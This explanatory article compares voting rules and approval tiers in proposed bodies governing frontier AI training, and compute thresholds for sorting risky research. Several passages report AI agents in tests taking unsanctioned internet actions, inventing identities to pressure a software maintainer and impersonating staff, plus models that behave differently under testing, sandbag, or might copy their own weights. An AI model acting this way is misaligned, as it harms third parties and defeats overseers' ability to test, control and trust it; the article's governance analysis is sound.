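# Tiered decision-making for high-risk AI research: approval thresholds, board votes and vetoes

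## What is being decided, and who can decide it

Tiered decision-making divides authority inside an organisation so that riskier decisions need the agreement of more people. The organisations considered here run or license dangerous AI research, such as the training of very capable models. An *executive director* (some proposals say director-general) runs the organisation from day to day and answers to a *board*, which votes on decisions the director may not make alone. A *tier* is a class of decisions that share one decision-maker and one voting rule. For example, the director might approve routine experiments and more than half of the board might approve larger ones, while the few irreversible steps might need a larger majority and the consent of someone with a veto. No international body of this kind exists for AI, but researchers have published designs for one, and AI companies already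 make such decisions under their own rules.

Suppose a project's engineers ask to begin a training run larger than any before it. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and developers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The engineers in this example ask for 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the Grok 4 figure, or roughly one year's growth at that rate. The executive director wants to go ahead. Six of the nine board members agree and three do not.

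The approval rule can determine whether a run starts, even when everyone's opinion of it stays the same. Suppose the director and six of the nine board members support the run. If the director decides alone, it can start that day. If five votes are required, it also starts, but only after the board has met and heard the objections. If seven are required, it falls one vote short. If someone such as the head of safety also has a veto, that person's objection blocks the run even with a seventh vote.

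The order can reverse if the people involved hold different opinions. A cautious director with sole authority would refuse a run that five eager board members would approve. Sole authority is therefore not always the most lenient arrangement, but it depends most on one person's judgement.

### What counts as high-risk AI research

High-risk AI research is work that could cause serious harm while it is under way, regardless of what happens to its results. Most of it consists of four activities, none of which requires a product or a customer: training more capable models, using models to automate AI research, testing models for dangerous capabilities, and widening a model's access to tools or networks.

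A trained model is a file of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Before release, the file is stored on the developer's servers, and staff may already use the model in their own work. Harm can come at that stage from a thief who copies the weights, an insider who misuses the model, or the model itself acting autonomously. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists all three risks and notes that outside checks on AI companies mostly do not cover them. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a plan for a US government project to build human-level AI, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that the danger could begin before training ends, because a powerful enough model might copy its own weights to outside machines or manipulate the people overseeing it.

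A training run is hard to judge in advance because nobody knows exactly what it will produce. Developers do not fully understand how performance depends on computation, and their own models' capabilities can surprise them. Testing after training removes only some of this uncertainty. Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

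The worry about automated AI research is that models could improve other models faster than people can follow. Lawmakers and regulators have begun to treat this as a separate risk. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models counts the capability to automate AI research among its sources of systemic risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their own models. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

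Testing AI models can itself be risky. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents, models that act over many steps without supervision, could solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

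AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as evaluators often do to see the most a model can do. No agent had broken out of its test environment. AISI is cautious about drawing conclusions from ten runs, because some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and it cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fiction. Still, for anyone designing approval rules, the decision that mattered was a routine one about network settings. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

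The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the same month, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet from a research environment and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state's claims about OpenAI's fault are allegations, but according to the complaint, OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a milder incident from October 2026. During another organisation's alignment evaluation (a test of whether models behave as intended), agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff but did not reach private data.

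### The voting rules

Boards build their procedures from a small stock of rules. The table below applies each of them to a board of nine.

| Rule | Meaning | On a nine-member board |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | Five votes, if the rules count all members |
| Supermajority | A required share above one half, such as two-thirds or 85% | Six votes for two-thirds, eight for 85% |
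| Unanimity | Every member votes in favour | Nine votes |
| Consensus | No member objects, usually without a formal vote | One firm objection is enough to stop a proposal |
| Veto | The power of one member or body to stop a decision that otherwise has enough votes | Eight votes in favour fail if the ninth member has a veto and uses it |
| Weighted voting | Members hold different numbers of votes, for instance by investment | A member with 52% of the votes can pass any simple-majority decision alone |
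| Double majority | A proposal must pass two separate counts | For example, six members who also supplied two-thirds of the funds |
| Quorum | The smallest number of members who must take part for a vote to be valid | With a quorum of seven, three absent members prevent any vote |
| Abstention | A member takes part but votes neither for nor against | The effect depends on what the rules count |

Under consensus, a member with doubts can let a proposal pass by staying silent, whereas strict unanimity requires that member to vote yes. A member can also hold a veto that no clause explicitly grants. At the International Monetary Fund, amendments need 85% of the weighted vote, and the United States alone holds enough votes to block them (Forethought, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, 2026). A *blocking minority* is a group of votes just large enough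 to keep a proposal below its required share. On a nine-member board that needs seven votes to approve a proposal, any three members form one.

The easiest choice to overlook is whether the threshold is a fraction of all members or only of those voting. On a board of nine, "two-thirds of members" always means six votes, while the number needed for "two-thirds of those voting" depends on attendance and abstentions. If five members support a training run, two oppose it and two abstain, the run has 71% of the votes cast but only 56% of the membership. It therefore passes if the rule requires two-thirds of those voting and fails if it requires two-thirds of members. When the rule counts all members, an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against.

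Loose wording can greatly reduce the number of votes needed for approval. A nine-member board might have a quorum of five, count abstainers towards it, and require approval from two-thirds of those voting. If five members attend, two abstain, and two of the remaining three approve, then two of the nine members have authorised something that the rulebook describes as needing a supermajority. A high quorum prevents this but lets opponents block a vote by staying away.

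Boards differ in their voting rules. Meta's Oversight Board rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, report that it decides by a majority of the members present and forbids abstention when it deliberates on cases. They also warn that setting a threshold or quorum too high can bias a board towards inaction.

### Why one rule does not fit every decision

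A research project may have many small training runs going at once, to tune settings or track down bugs, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, and the greatest risks probably lie in the largest model. If the board of nine required seven votes for everything, seven busy people would have to approve each small run. The work would stall, or members would start signing without reading, and the rule would then offer little protection against a dangerous proposal. If the director could approve everything alone, the small runs would go through quickly, but so would a request to connect a new and poorly understood model to the internet.

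The legal scholars Posner and Sykes, whom Forethought quotes, say that raising the required majority increases *decision costs*, because more members must agree, and reduces *exploitation costs*, because a majority can override fewer members. On decision costs, Forethought's note also cites a survey in which people who worked at international organisations rated their problem-solving lower where the rules called for consensus. The note is an informal review, written in about 20 hours by someone who disclaims expertise.

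A bad decision about dangerous research can injure people who have no seat on the board. A *false approval* allows research that is too dangerous, and a *false refusal* forbids research that is acceptable. Raising the approval threshold makes false approvals rarer and false refusals more common, as long as members judge proposals as they did before. The two errors are seldom equally bad. Engineers can resubmit a rejected training run next month with better evidence, but nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. Delay has drawbacks too, and a project that fears its rivals may accept more risk to avoid it.

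That difference is the basis for tiers, which make approval easy where a mistake would be small or reversible and harder where it would be neither. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for matters such as a new evaluation technique and supermajorities for matters such as using a newly trained model internally. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a rough precedent from another field. Its five commissioners set binding policy and settle appeals, while lower levels of the agency hold much of its authority, including most licensing of individual plants.

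A weakness of tiering is that someone must put each proposal in the right tier and keep checking that it still belongs there. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The activity stayed the same, but the models grew more dangerous, so the decision no longer belonged in the bottom tier.

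### An international project, a national project and a company

The effects of a seven-vote rule depend on who votes and what outvoted members can do. In an international project, the members are states. The argument for such a project starts from the fact that accidents and misuse cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) stresses that a country that regulates its own developers well is still exposed to everyone else's. States can also decline to join, so the voting rule has to attract members as well as produce good decisions. Requiring unanimity makes it safe for states to join but slows decisions. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open question.

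A national project answers to one government. Its board might consist of technical experts whose authority comes from an act of the legislature, which could later amend that act. The board would have no foreign members whose agreement it needed, but also none who could restrain the government behind it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares national and international projects and tentatively favors an international one, because it would constrain any single country's power. It identifies more bureaucracy and more participants from whom secrets could leak as drawbacks.

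In a company, "the board" usually means the board of directors, which can replace the senior executives. Some companies add a separate ethics board, but its decisions may have little force. Schuett and colleagues explain that senior management or the directors can disband an internal ethics board at will. An external ethics board can bind the company only by contract, so if the company ignores it, the worst it faces legally is liability for breach of contract. When they wrote, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board with binding powers, and those powers covered content moderation, not research.

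Most frontier AI research nevertheless takes place in companies, and outsiders know little about how those companies decide to use a new model internally. Companies have become more open about their public releases, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that some researchers suspect governance mechanisms for internal use may be largely absent.

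## How published AI proposals allocate these decisions

Four published proposals describe their voting bodies in enough detail to show who could approve the training run in the opening example. A draft treaty between the United States and China would make the run illegal. Under one plan for an international project, the United States could approve it even if every other member objected. A plan for a US government project would require a supermajority of an expert board to approve it. In a proposed European laboratory, who could approve the run depends on whether it counts as "significant", a term the laboratory's designers have not yet defined.

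### A treaty that bans the largest runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it can be done safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. The run in the example is 2,500 times over the limit, so somebody would have to change the rule or grant an exemption before it could start.

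The treaty's board is an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. A technical body under the Council proposes changes to the compute limits, keeps a list of permitted training methods and coordinates monitoring. A Director-General, the treaty's version of an executive director, runs the technical body. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and sets the budget and overall policy.

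The Council acts by consensus, so a proposal that starts there fails unless both member states agree. Any decision of the technical body stands without their approval unless one of them vetoes it. Scher and colleagues wanted the technical body to be able to move quickly, with the veto as a check.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute limits, the size below which chip clusters are exempt from monitoring, or the boundary of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. For example, if the Director-General learned of a method for training powerful models with much less compute, they could lower the threshold for the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Both states would have to comply for the 30 days. If either then refused to confirm the change, the threshold would return to 10²⁴, even though the method would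 still exist.

Deadlock therefore leaves the existing ban in place. This mostly favours restraint, because neither state can license a huge run without the other. But the two states also cannot tighten the ban unless they agree, and a fixed limit weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which should slow these gains, but if they continued, a deadlocked council would have no lasting remedy.

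Individual runs have a stricter rule. A run between the two limits needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors present at the facility. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and the run does not start if they disagree.

The technical body can exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or safety evaluations, and an exemption can cover runs above the ban threshold. It stands unless a Council member vetoes it. A state that does not act would therefore allow an exempted run, but would block an ordinary one because its inspectors had not signed.

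Read literally, the broad veto has no exception for pause orders, which the technical body can issue if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities in training. The United States could therefore veto a pause in an American training run, and China could veto one in a Chinese run. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this problem in their notes on these articles. Exempting pause orders from the veto would fix it.

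The Council must also agree by consensus before inspectors can visit a site suspected of breaking the rules. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not exclude the suspected state from that decision, so either member could refuse an inspection on its own territory. However, both countries keep their own intelligence operations, and the technical body must share everything it learns with them. The draft also treats action against a dangerous project as possible self-defence. If the Council deadlocks over a suspected violation, each state therefore decides for itself what to do.

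Scher and colleagues limit the Council to two voting members because, they argue, decision-making power should reflect who leads in AI, and an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties must consent. They expect the Council may grow, though each new member would add another veto. The Council can also invite other countries to join its debates without a vote. Under this arrangement, most countries would have to obey limits they have no formal power to change. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

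### An international project with an American majority

Other researchers would let one international body build the most advanced AI instead of banning it outright. An early version was the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.) Only MAGIC would have been allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else. The three presented it as a vision of the future and left the detailed rules for enforcing the moratorium to others.

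Forethought's plan, by the philosopher William MacAskill, also proposes a monopoly but describes voting in much more detail. It has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to the supply chain for advanced chips. Members invest in the project and receive votes according to their equity. MacAskill modelled the plan on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation.

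The United States receives 52% of the equity and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The project sells the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need a double majority, meaning two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine).

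If every share carries a vote, the United States has 52% of the votes. That is enough to decide ordinary matters alone, which takes more than half, and to block any major decision, which takes 66.7%. The other founders hold another 15%, so all nine founders together have 67% and can pass a major decision even if the rest of the world opposes it.

However, many of those shares may carry no vote. Companies cannot vote with the shares they buy. The countries in good standing are not members, and a seat on the project's board requires more than 1% of the investment, which few if any of them would have. The 23% for sale will also take time to sell. The table below shows how the American share changes depending on which shares are counted.

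| Shares that carry votes | Total points | US share of the vote | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders, plus all 23 points for sale if countries buy them | 90 | 57.8% | No, it needs 8 more points |
| All shares | 100 | 52% | No, it needs 14.7 more points |

The United States has 52 points, which is two-thirds of 78, so it can meet the two-thirds requirement alone as long as no more than 78 points carry votes. That would probably be the case when the project starts. If the countries in good standing have no votes, other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points on offer before the United States needed another country's votes.

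Until then, only the count of founders does so. To pass a major decision, the United States would need five of the other eight founders to agree, and any four founders could block it.

The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits the separate count of founders, so major decisions can pass with two-thirds of the vote share alone. With only the founders voting, the United States could then choose which company builds the AI, decide when to deploy it, release its weights and amend the treaty without the support of any ally. That would defeat the plan's aim of constraining any single country. The omission may be an oversight, and one extra clause would fix it. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

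The list of major decisions has a gap that matters more for research. It covers deployment, the release of weights and the principles the AI should follow, but not the start of a training run. Member countries need the project's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP themselves, and the project can also change that limit. Neither decision is on the list, so both would need only a simple majority of the votes, which the United States holds. At 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the run in the opening example would fall under this rule. The other members have some influence earlier, because the project must follow a scaling policy that needs two-thirds of the votes, and they could try to add stricter approval rules to it.

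Deadlock over a major decision usually leads to caution, since the project cannot deploy a model or release its weights. But Forethought's list of major decisions also includes enforcing the project's agreements and deciding whether a country is still in good standing. Deadlock over these could protect a country that breaks the rules, and the United States could block enforcement against itself.

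MacAskill would back up the votes with technical controls, because half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, which might seize them and ignore the other members. The leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the project would also enforce the six-of-nine rule by encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. If one founder could use the switches alone, every founder would in practice have a veto over all the project's work.

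MacAskill would give the United States this much power because he thinks it would probably not join otherwise. It already leads in AI, and the likely alternative is that it dominates without partners. The voting shares are meant to be temporary, and the draft treaty calls for a permanent arrangement within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

### A board of experts inside one government

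Hastings-Woodhouse instead assumes that the US government has already taken control of AGI development, and her report takes no position on whether it should. Because she has no other states to satisfy, she can choose board members for their knowledge of AI risk.

The board's two main powers would be to approve or forbid the training of a large model at a new scale of computation, and to decide which kinds of research the project may use a finished model for. An act of Congress would make its decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where a panel of four physicists could only advise the committee that considered the use of the atomic bomb.

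Before each major step, such as starting a training run or giving a model access to new systems, the engineers would present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board accepted the safety case. Resuming training after a pause would also require a supermajority, while reversible decisions would need only a simple majority.

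She gives a change to what the technical teams must report as an example of a reversible decision. The board could restore a reporting requirement it had dropped, but it might not know that it needed to, because the missing reports could have contained the warning. Relaxing the requirements therefore probably belongs with the decisions that need a supermajority, though adding to them can safely stay where she puts it.

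Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the size of the supermajority or the board. She offers two agencies as models for appointing board members, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and each has up to five members. On a board of five, three votes are a simple majority, so a supermajority must mean four or five votes. A board of nine allows more thresholds, and the choice could decide the opening example, where the run has six votes, enough for two-thirds but not for 70%.

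The President could order an immediate halt to training, but nobody could order a run to start without the board's approval. If the board cannot agree, the work stops where it is. If Congress copied the two nuclear agencies, the President would nominate the board's members and the Senate would confirm them, so a President determined to go faster could gradually appoint members more willing to approve runs. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board limits this by reserving at least two of its five seats for people outside the largest party.

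Choosing experts is harder in AI than in nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how seriously people took the risk. She therefore wants to select members for their understanding of catastrophic risk rather than their general research record. That seems sensible for people who must judge safety cases, but it would also tend to produce a more cautious board. The number of runs approved under the two-thirds rule could therefore depend heavily on which experts are chosen.

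She would limit the board to questions of technical safety and leave strategy to other parts of the government, partly to keep the board from holding too much power. She admits that safety and strategy are hard to separate in practice, because fear of a rival country can lead a member to accept a weaker safety case.

### A European laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants Europe to build a large public laboratory for trustworthy AI, inspired by the particle-physics centre CERN. Its second report on the idea, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), describes how the institution would work. The report divides decisions by kind, into daily management and high-level strategy, rather than assigning them by risk to a director, a board majority and a supermajority with a veto.

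An executive director would run the laboratory with four other directors, could appoint and dismiss them, and would have the final say over internal decisions. A board with one political representative from each member country would appoint the executive director and decide who may join. It would also approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions", meaning how far to scale up the laboratory's programmes and how widely to share its models. The run in the opening example might well qualify, but the blueprint sets no threshold, so somebody would have to decide each time whether a proposal was significant enough to go to the board.

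Petropoulos and colleagues want politicians on the board because they expect governments to seek influence over AI in any case, and think it better for them to do so openly. They also want to keep those politicians out of daily work, because a country with power over individual programmes might favour the ones that help its own industry. Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians, one on the laboratory's mission and the other on scaling and deployment.

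Petropoulos and colleagues propose tentative voting rules. A country's votes could depend partly on how much it invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Strategic decisions, such as changes to operations or to the policy on new members, could need a supermajority of all full members and another among the founders. The exact threshold is left for the founders to negotiate. The proposal also suggests an extra seat for the European Commission, which would break ties. A tie-breaker is useful mainly under a simple majority, so they presumably expect the board to settle some matters that way, but they do not say which ones.

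No single country would have a veto. If every country in the EU and the wider European Economic Area joined, along with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, the board would have 33 national members, and individual vetoes could easily paralyse it. The blueprint also allows the laboratory to suspend the votes of a member that deliberately obstructs its mission, or to expel that member. The founders would need to define obstruction carefully. Otherwise, a group of countries that kept voting against dangerous projects, as a blocking minority is meant to, could risk losing its votes.

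The laboratory's leaders would assign each research programme to a lower or upper security tier based on its risk, after a three-month trial period. Sensitive work in the upper tier would almost always stay with in-house teams. The tiers determine who has access to the research but don't affect how many votes it needs.

A planned document called the Responsible Governance Plan comes closer to tiered voting. It would set triggers in advance for adding new checks as the laboratory's AI becomes more capable, for example before the release of a very powerful model. The founders could use it to require larger majorities for riskier work, though it has not yet been written. Petropoulos and colleagues are inconsistent about who must approve the plan. In one place they require the consent of both the board and the executive director, and in another they suggest that the board alone could have the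 final say. Requiring both would let the director veto a plan that might reduce the director's own powers.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in its *RAISE the bar submission* that a planned EU initiative, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, could become the laboratory's research hub if the EU designs it properly.

### Leaving the decision with companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AI development to private companies instead of creating a new international project. The companies would open their shares to investors from around the world and operate under the laws of the country where they are based. A company could decline to start a training run, and its host government could forbid one.

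This arrangement is attractive because company law and government regulation already exist, so nobody would have to negotiate a new voting system. People in other countries would share in the profits and could have a shareholder's ordinary influence, but their governments would have no vote on a run that might endanger their citizens.

The company's power to refuse may also be weaker than it looks. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the US Defense Production Act lets the executive branch make companies accept national defence contracts, although experts dispute how far this would work for AI. The more likely problem is that neither side wants to refuse, in which case two vetoes offer little protection. A company that expects large profits and a government that fears a foreign rival may both want the run to go ahead.

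### The designs compared

The table sets out who decides under each design and what happens if the people who must agree do not.

| Proposal | Routine decisions | Most serious decisions | Who can stop them alone | Result of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, unless a Council member vetoes | Consensus of the United States and China | Either country | Existing limits stay, and urgent changes lapse after 30 days |
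| Forethought | Simple majority of votes, which the United States holds | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The United States | No deployment or release of weights, but no enforcement either |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Simple majority of the expert board | Supermajority of the board, no figure given | The President, for training runs | Work stops at its current stage |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Executive director | Weighted supermajority, possibly with a second one among founders | No single country | Major proposals fail, and the Commission may break ties on others |
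| Bostrom | Company | Company and host government | Either of them | The run does not start |

None of these proposals has all three tiers of approval, from a director to a board majority to a supermajority with a veto. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest, but she says little about what a director could approve alone, and the President's power to halt training does not extend to the board's other decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues give their director a clear role but do not make the voting rule depend on the level of danger. Including all three tiers would require combining parts of several proposals. No organisation has yet tried any of these proposals on real decisions about frontier AI.

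The proposals also differ in which actions they treat as serious. Forethought's plan focuses on what happens to a model after training, while Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a supermajority before training begins. If the danger can arise during training or internal use, as she argues, the other founders would become involved too late under Forethought's rules.

### Whether to build a joint project at all

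*A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that effort should go into a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, rather than into another research centre. It says that the world lacks enforcement, and that without a pause elsewhere, a new laboratory would be two or three generations behind the leading companies. It adds that "a center without teeth" would not change those companies' incentives.

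This is a serious objection to the European laboratory, because its board would vote only on the laboratory's own work. It is a weaker objection to Forethought's plan, in which members agree to stop frontier training outside the project and countries that refuse lose access to trade in AI. An inspection body also faces the problem of voting, because someone has to decide when to inspect a suspicious site. Under the MIRI treaty, the country that owns the site could say no.

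Scher and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody, including regulators and any international body, yet knows how to make very advanced AI reliably do what people want. If they are right, a better voting rule can only make approval of a large training run less likely. It cannot make the run safe, because the voters have no sound way to tell a good safety case from a bad one.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts much of this. She thinks engineers cannot yet produce full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that her project would probably have to pause. A board that held to her standard would therefore refuse the most ambitious runs for now, much as the MIRI treaty would. Under the treaty, two rival states would have to agree before those runs could go ahead, while the national project would require enough votes on one board, inside a government that had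 probably started the project to reach AGI first.

The case for a joint project is that it could keep the benefits of advanced AI while giving its members more control over the pace. Forethought argues that a project with a monopoly could slow down at a critical moment, and that even a pause of a few months might be very valuable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their ban would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets during inspections. They also leave room for a joint project later, since one of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a board could soon have enough evidence to justify approval.

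## Sorting research into risk levels

A board can weigh the evidence for a proposal only if someone first decides that the proposal should go to the board. A rule requiring seven votes for dangerous training runs won't apply to a run that the organisation has filed as routine. An organisation can sort projects by how much computing power they use, what the model can do, whether mistakes would be reversible, and how far the work reaches outside the laboratory. It also needs a way to sort projects when it doesn't know these things.

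### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest test to apply, because engineers can estimate how much a run will use before it starts. Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on it and set a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models.

| Training computation | New model | Further training of a model older than the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
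| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Monitored, with prior approval | Monitored, with prior approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored, with prior approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Existing models need the lower limit because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of which anyone can download. The treaty could not stop people from using these models, but it could stop large modifications to them.

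The 10²² threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach it. Anyone planning a larger run would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, and could use only methods on an approved list.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

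Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so computation serves as a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, from 2020, with the much newer gpt-oss-20b. Both took about the same amount of computation to train, so a compute threshold would put them in the same tier, even though the newer model does substantially better on a standard test of general knowledge.

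The threshold also misses *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. The threshold likewise misses any change that involves no training, such as connecting a finished model to the internet.

### How fast a fixed limit ages

Because training methods improve, a limit on computation has to fall over time to keep out equally capable models. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP must fall to 10²⁴ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall each year, which would bring the limit to 10²⁴ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, after two years.

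The threefold figure comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses that study, along with a similar estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models. Several analyses of more recent models suggest a much faster fall.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. It then uses families of models trained by the same recipe to separate the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods. Its central estimate is that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of six each year, but estimates from the three usable families ranged from 1 to 50.

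MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, between 2023 and 2025, the least computation any model had needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. These figures imply that the assumption in the treaty, which also came from MIRI, may be far too low. The guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

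The lowest figure in the table below is a yearly rate that Epoch AI calculated from the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The last column shows how long it would take until a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today could be trained with 10²² FLOP, the threshold below which the treaty requires no approval.

| Yearly fall | Source of the figure | 10²⁴ limit after two years | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
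|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 × 10²³ | 5.8 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.0 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI, expected | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high estimate | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

After two years at the tenfold rate, the ban would have to start at the level where monitoring starts today. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that lowering the threshold works only while inspectors can still find the computers. If one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computing power would probably become unworkable.

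A ban might slow the fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations that help more as runs get larger. If so, capping the size of runs would also cap much of the benefit. But Epoch AI points out that the paper's finding extrapolates from experiments at or below 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³. Better training data may also explain much of the recent progress. It would be risky to design a limit on the assumption that progress will slow.

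A safer rule would lower the limit by a set factor each year and let a regular review change that factor. Another option is to measure *effective compute*, which is the computation used multiplied by the gain from better methods. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's whenever it rose fourfold, and Google DeepMind's whenever it rose sixfold. Effective compute should remain useful for longer than a raw count, but calculating it requires knowing how fast methods improve, and estimates of that rate disagree.

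### Measured capability

Testing trained models can catch small, efficient ones that fall below a compute limit. It can also find specific dangers, such as skill at hacking, that are hard to predict from total computation.

The hard part is deciding which result should change a project's tier. When Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed the companies' frameworks in 2025, Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would place a model in its next safety level, and xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would trigger a response. She recommends developing tests for abilities sufficient to cause large-scale harm, since many existing tests measure much easier tasks. She would also require teams to report a capability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop.

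Capability tests can't help before the first training run, because there is no model to test yet. After that, a model may score low because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or because the testers didn't try the situation that would reveal the capability. A high score is therefore much better evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks it. It makes sense for a high score to move a project up a tier automatically, but a low score should never be enough to move it down.

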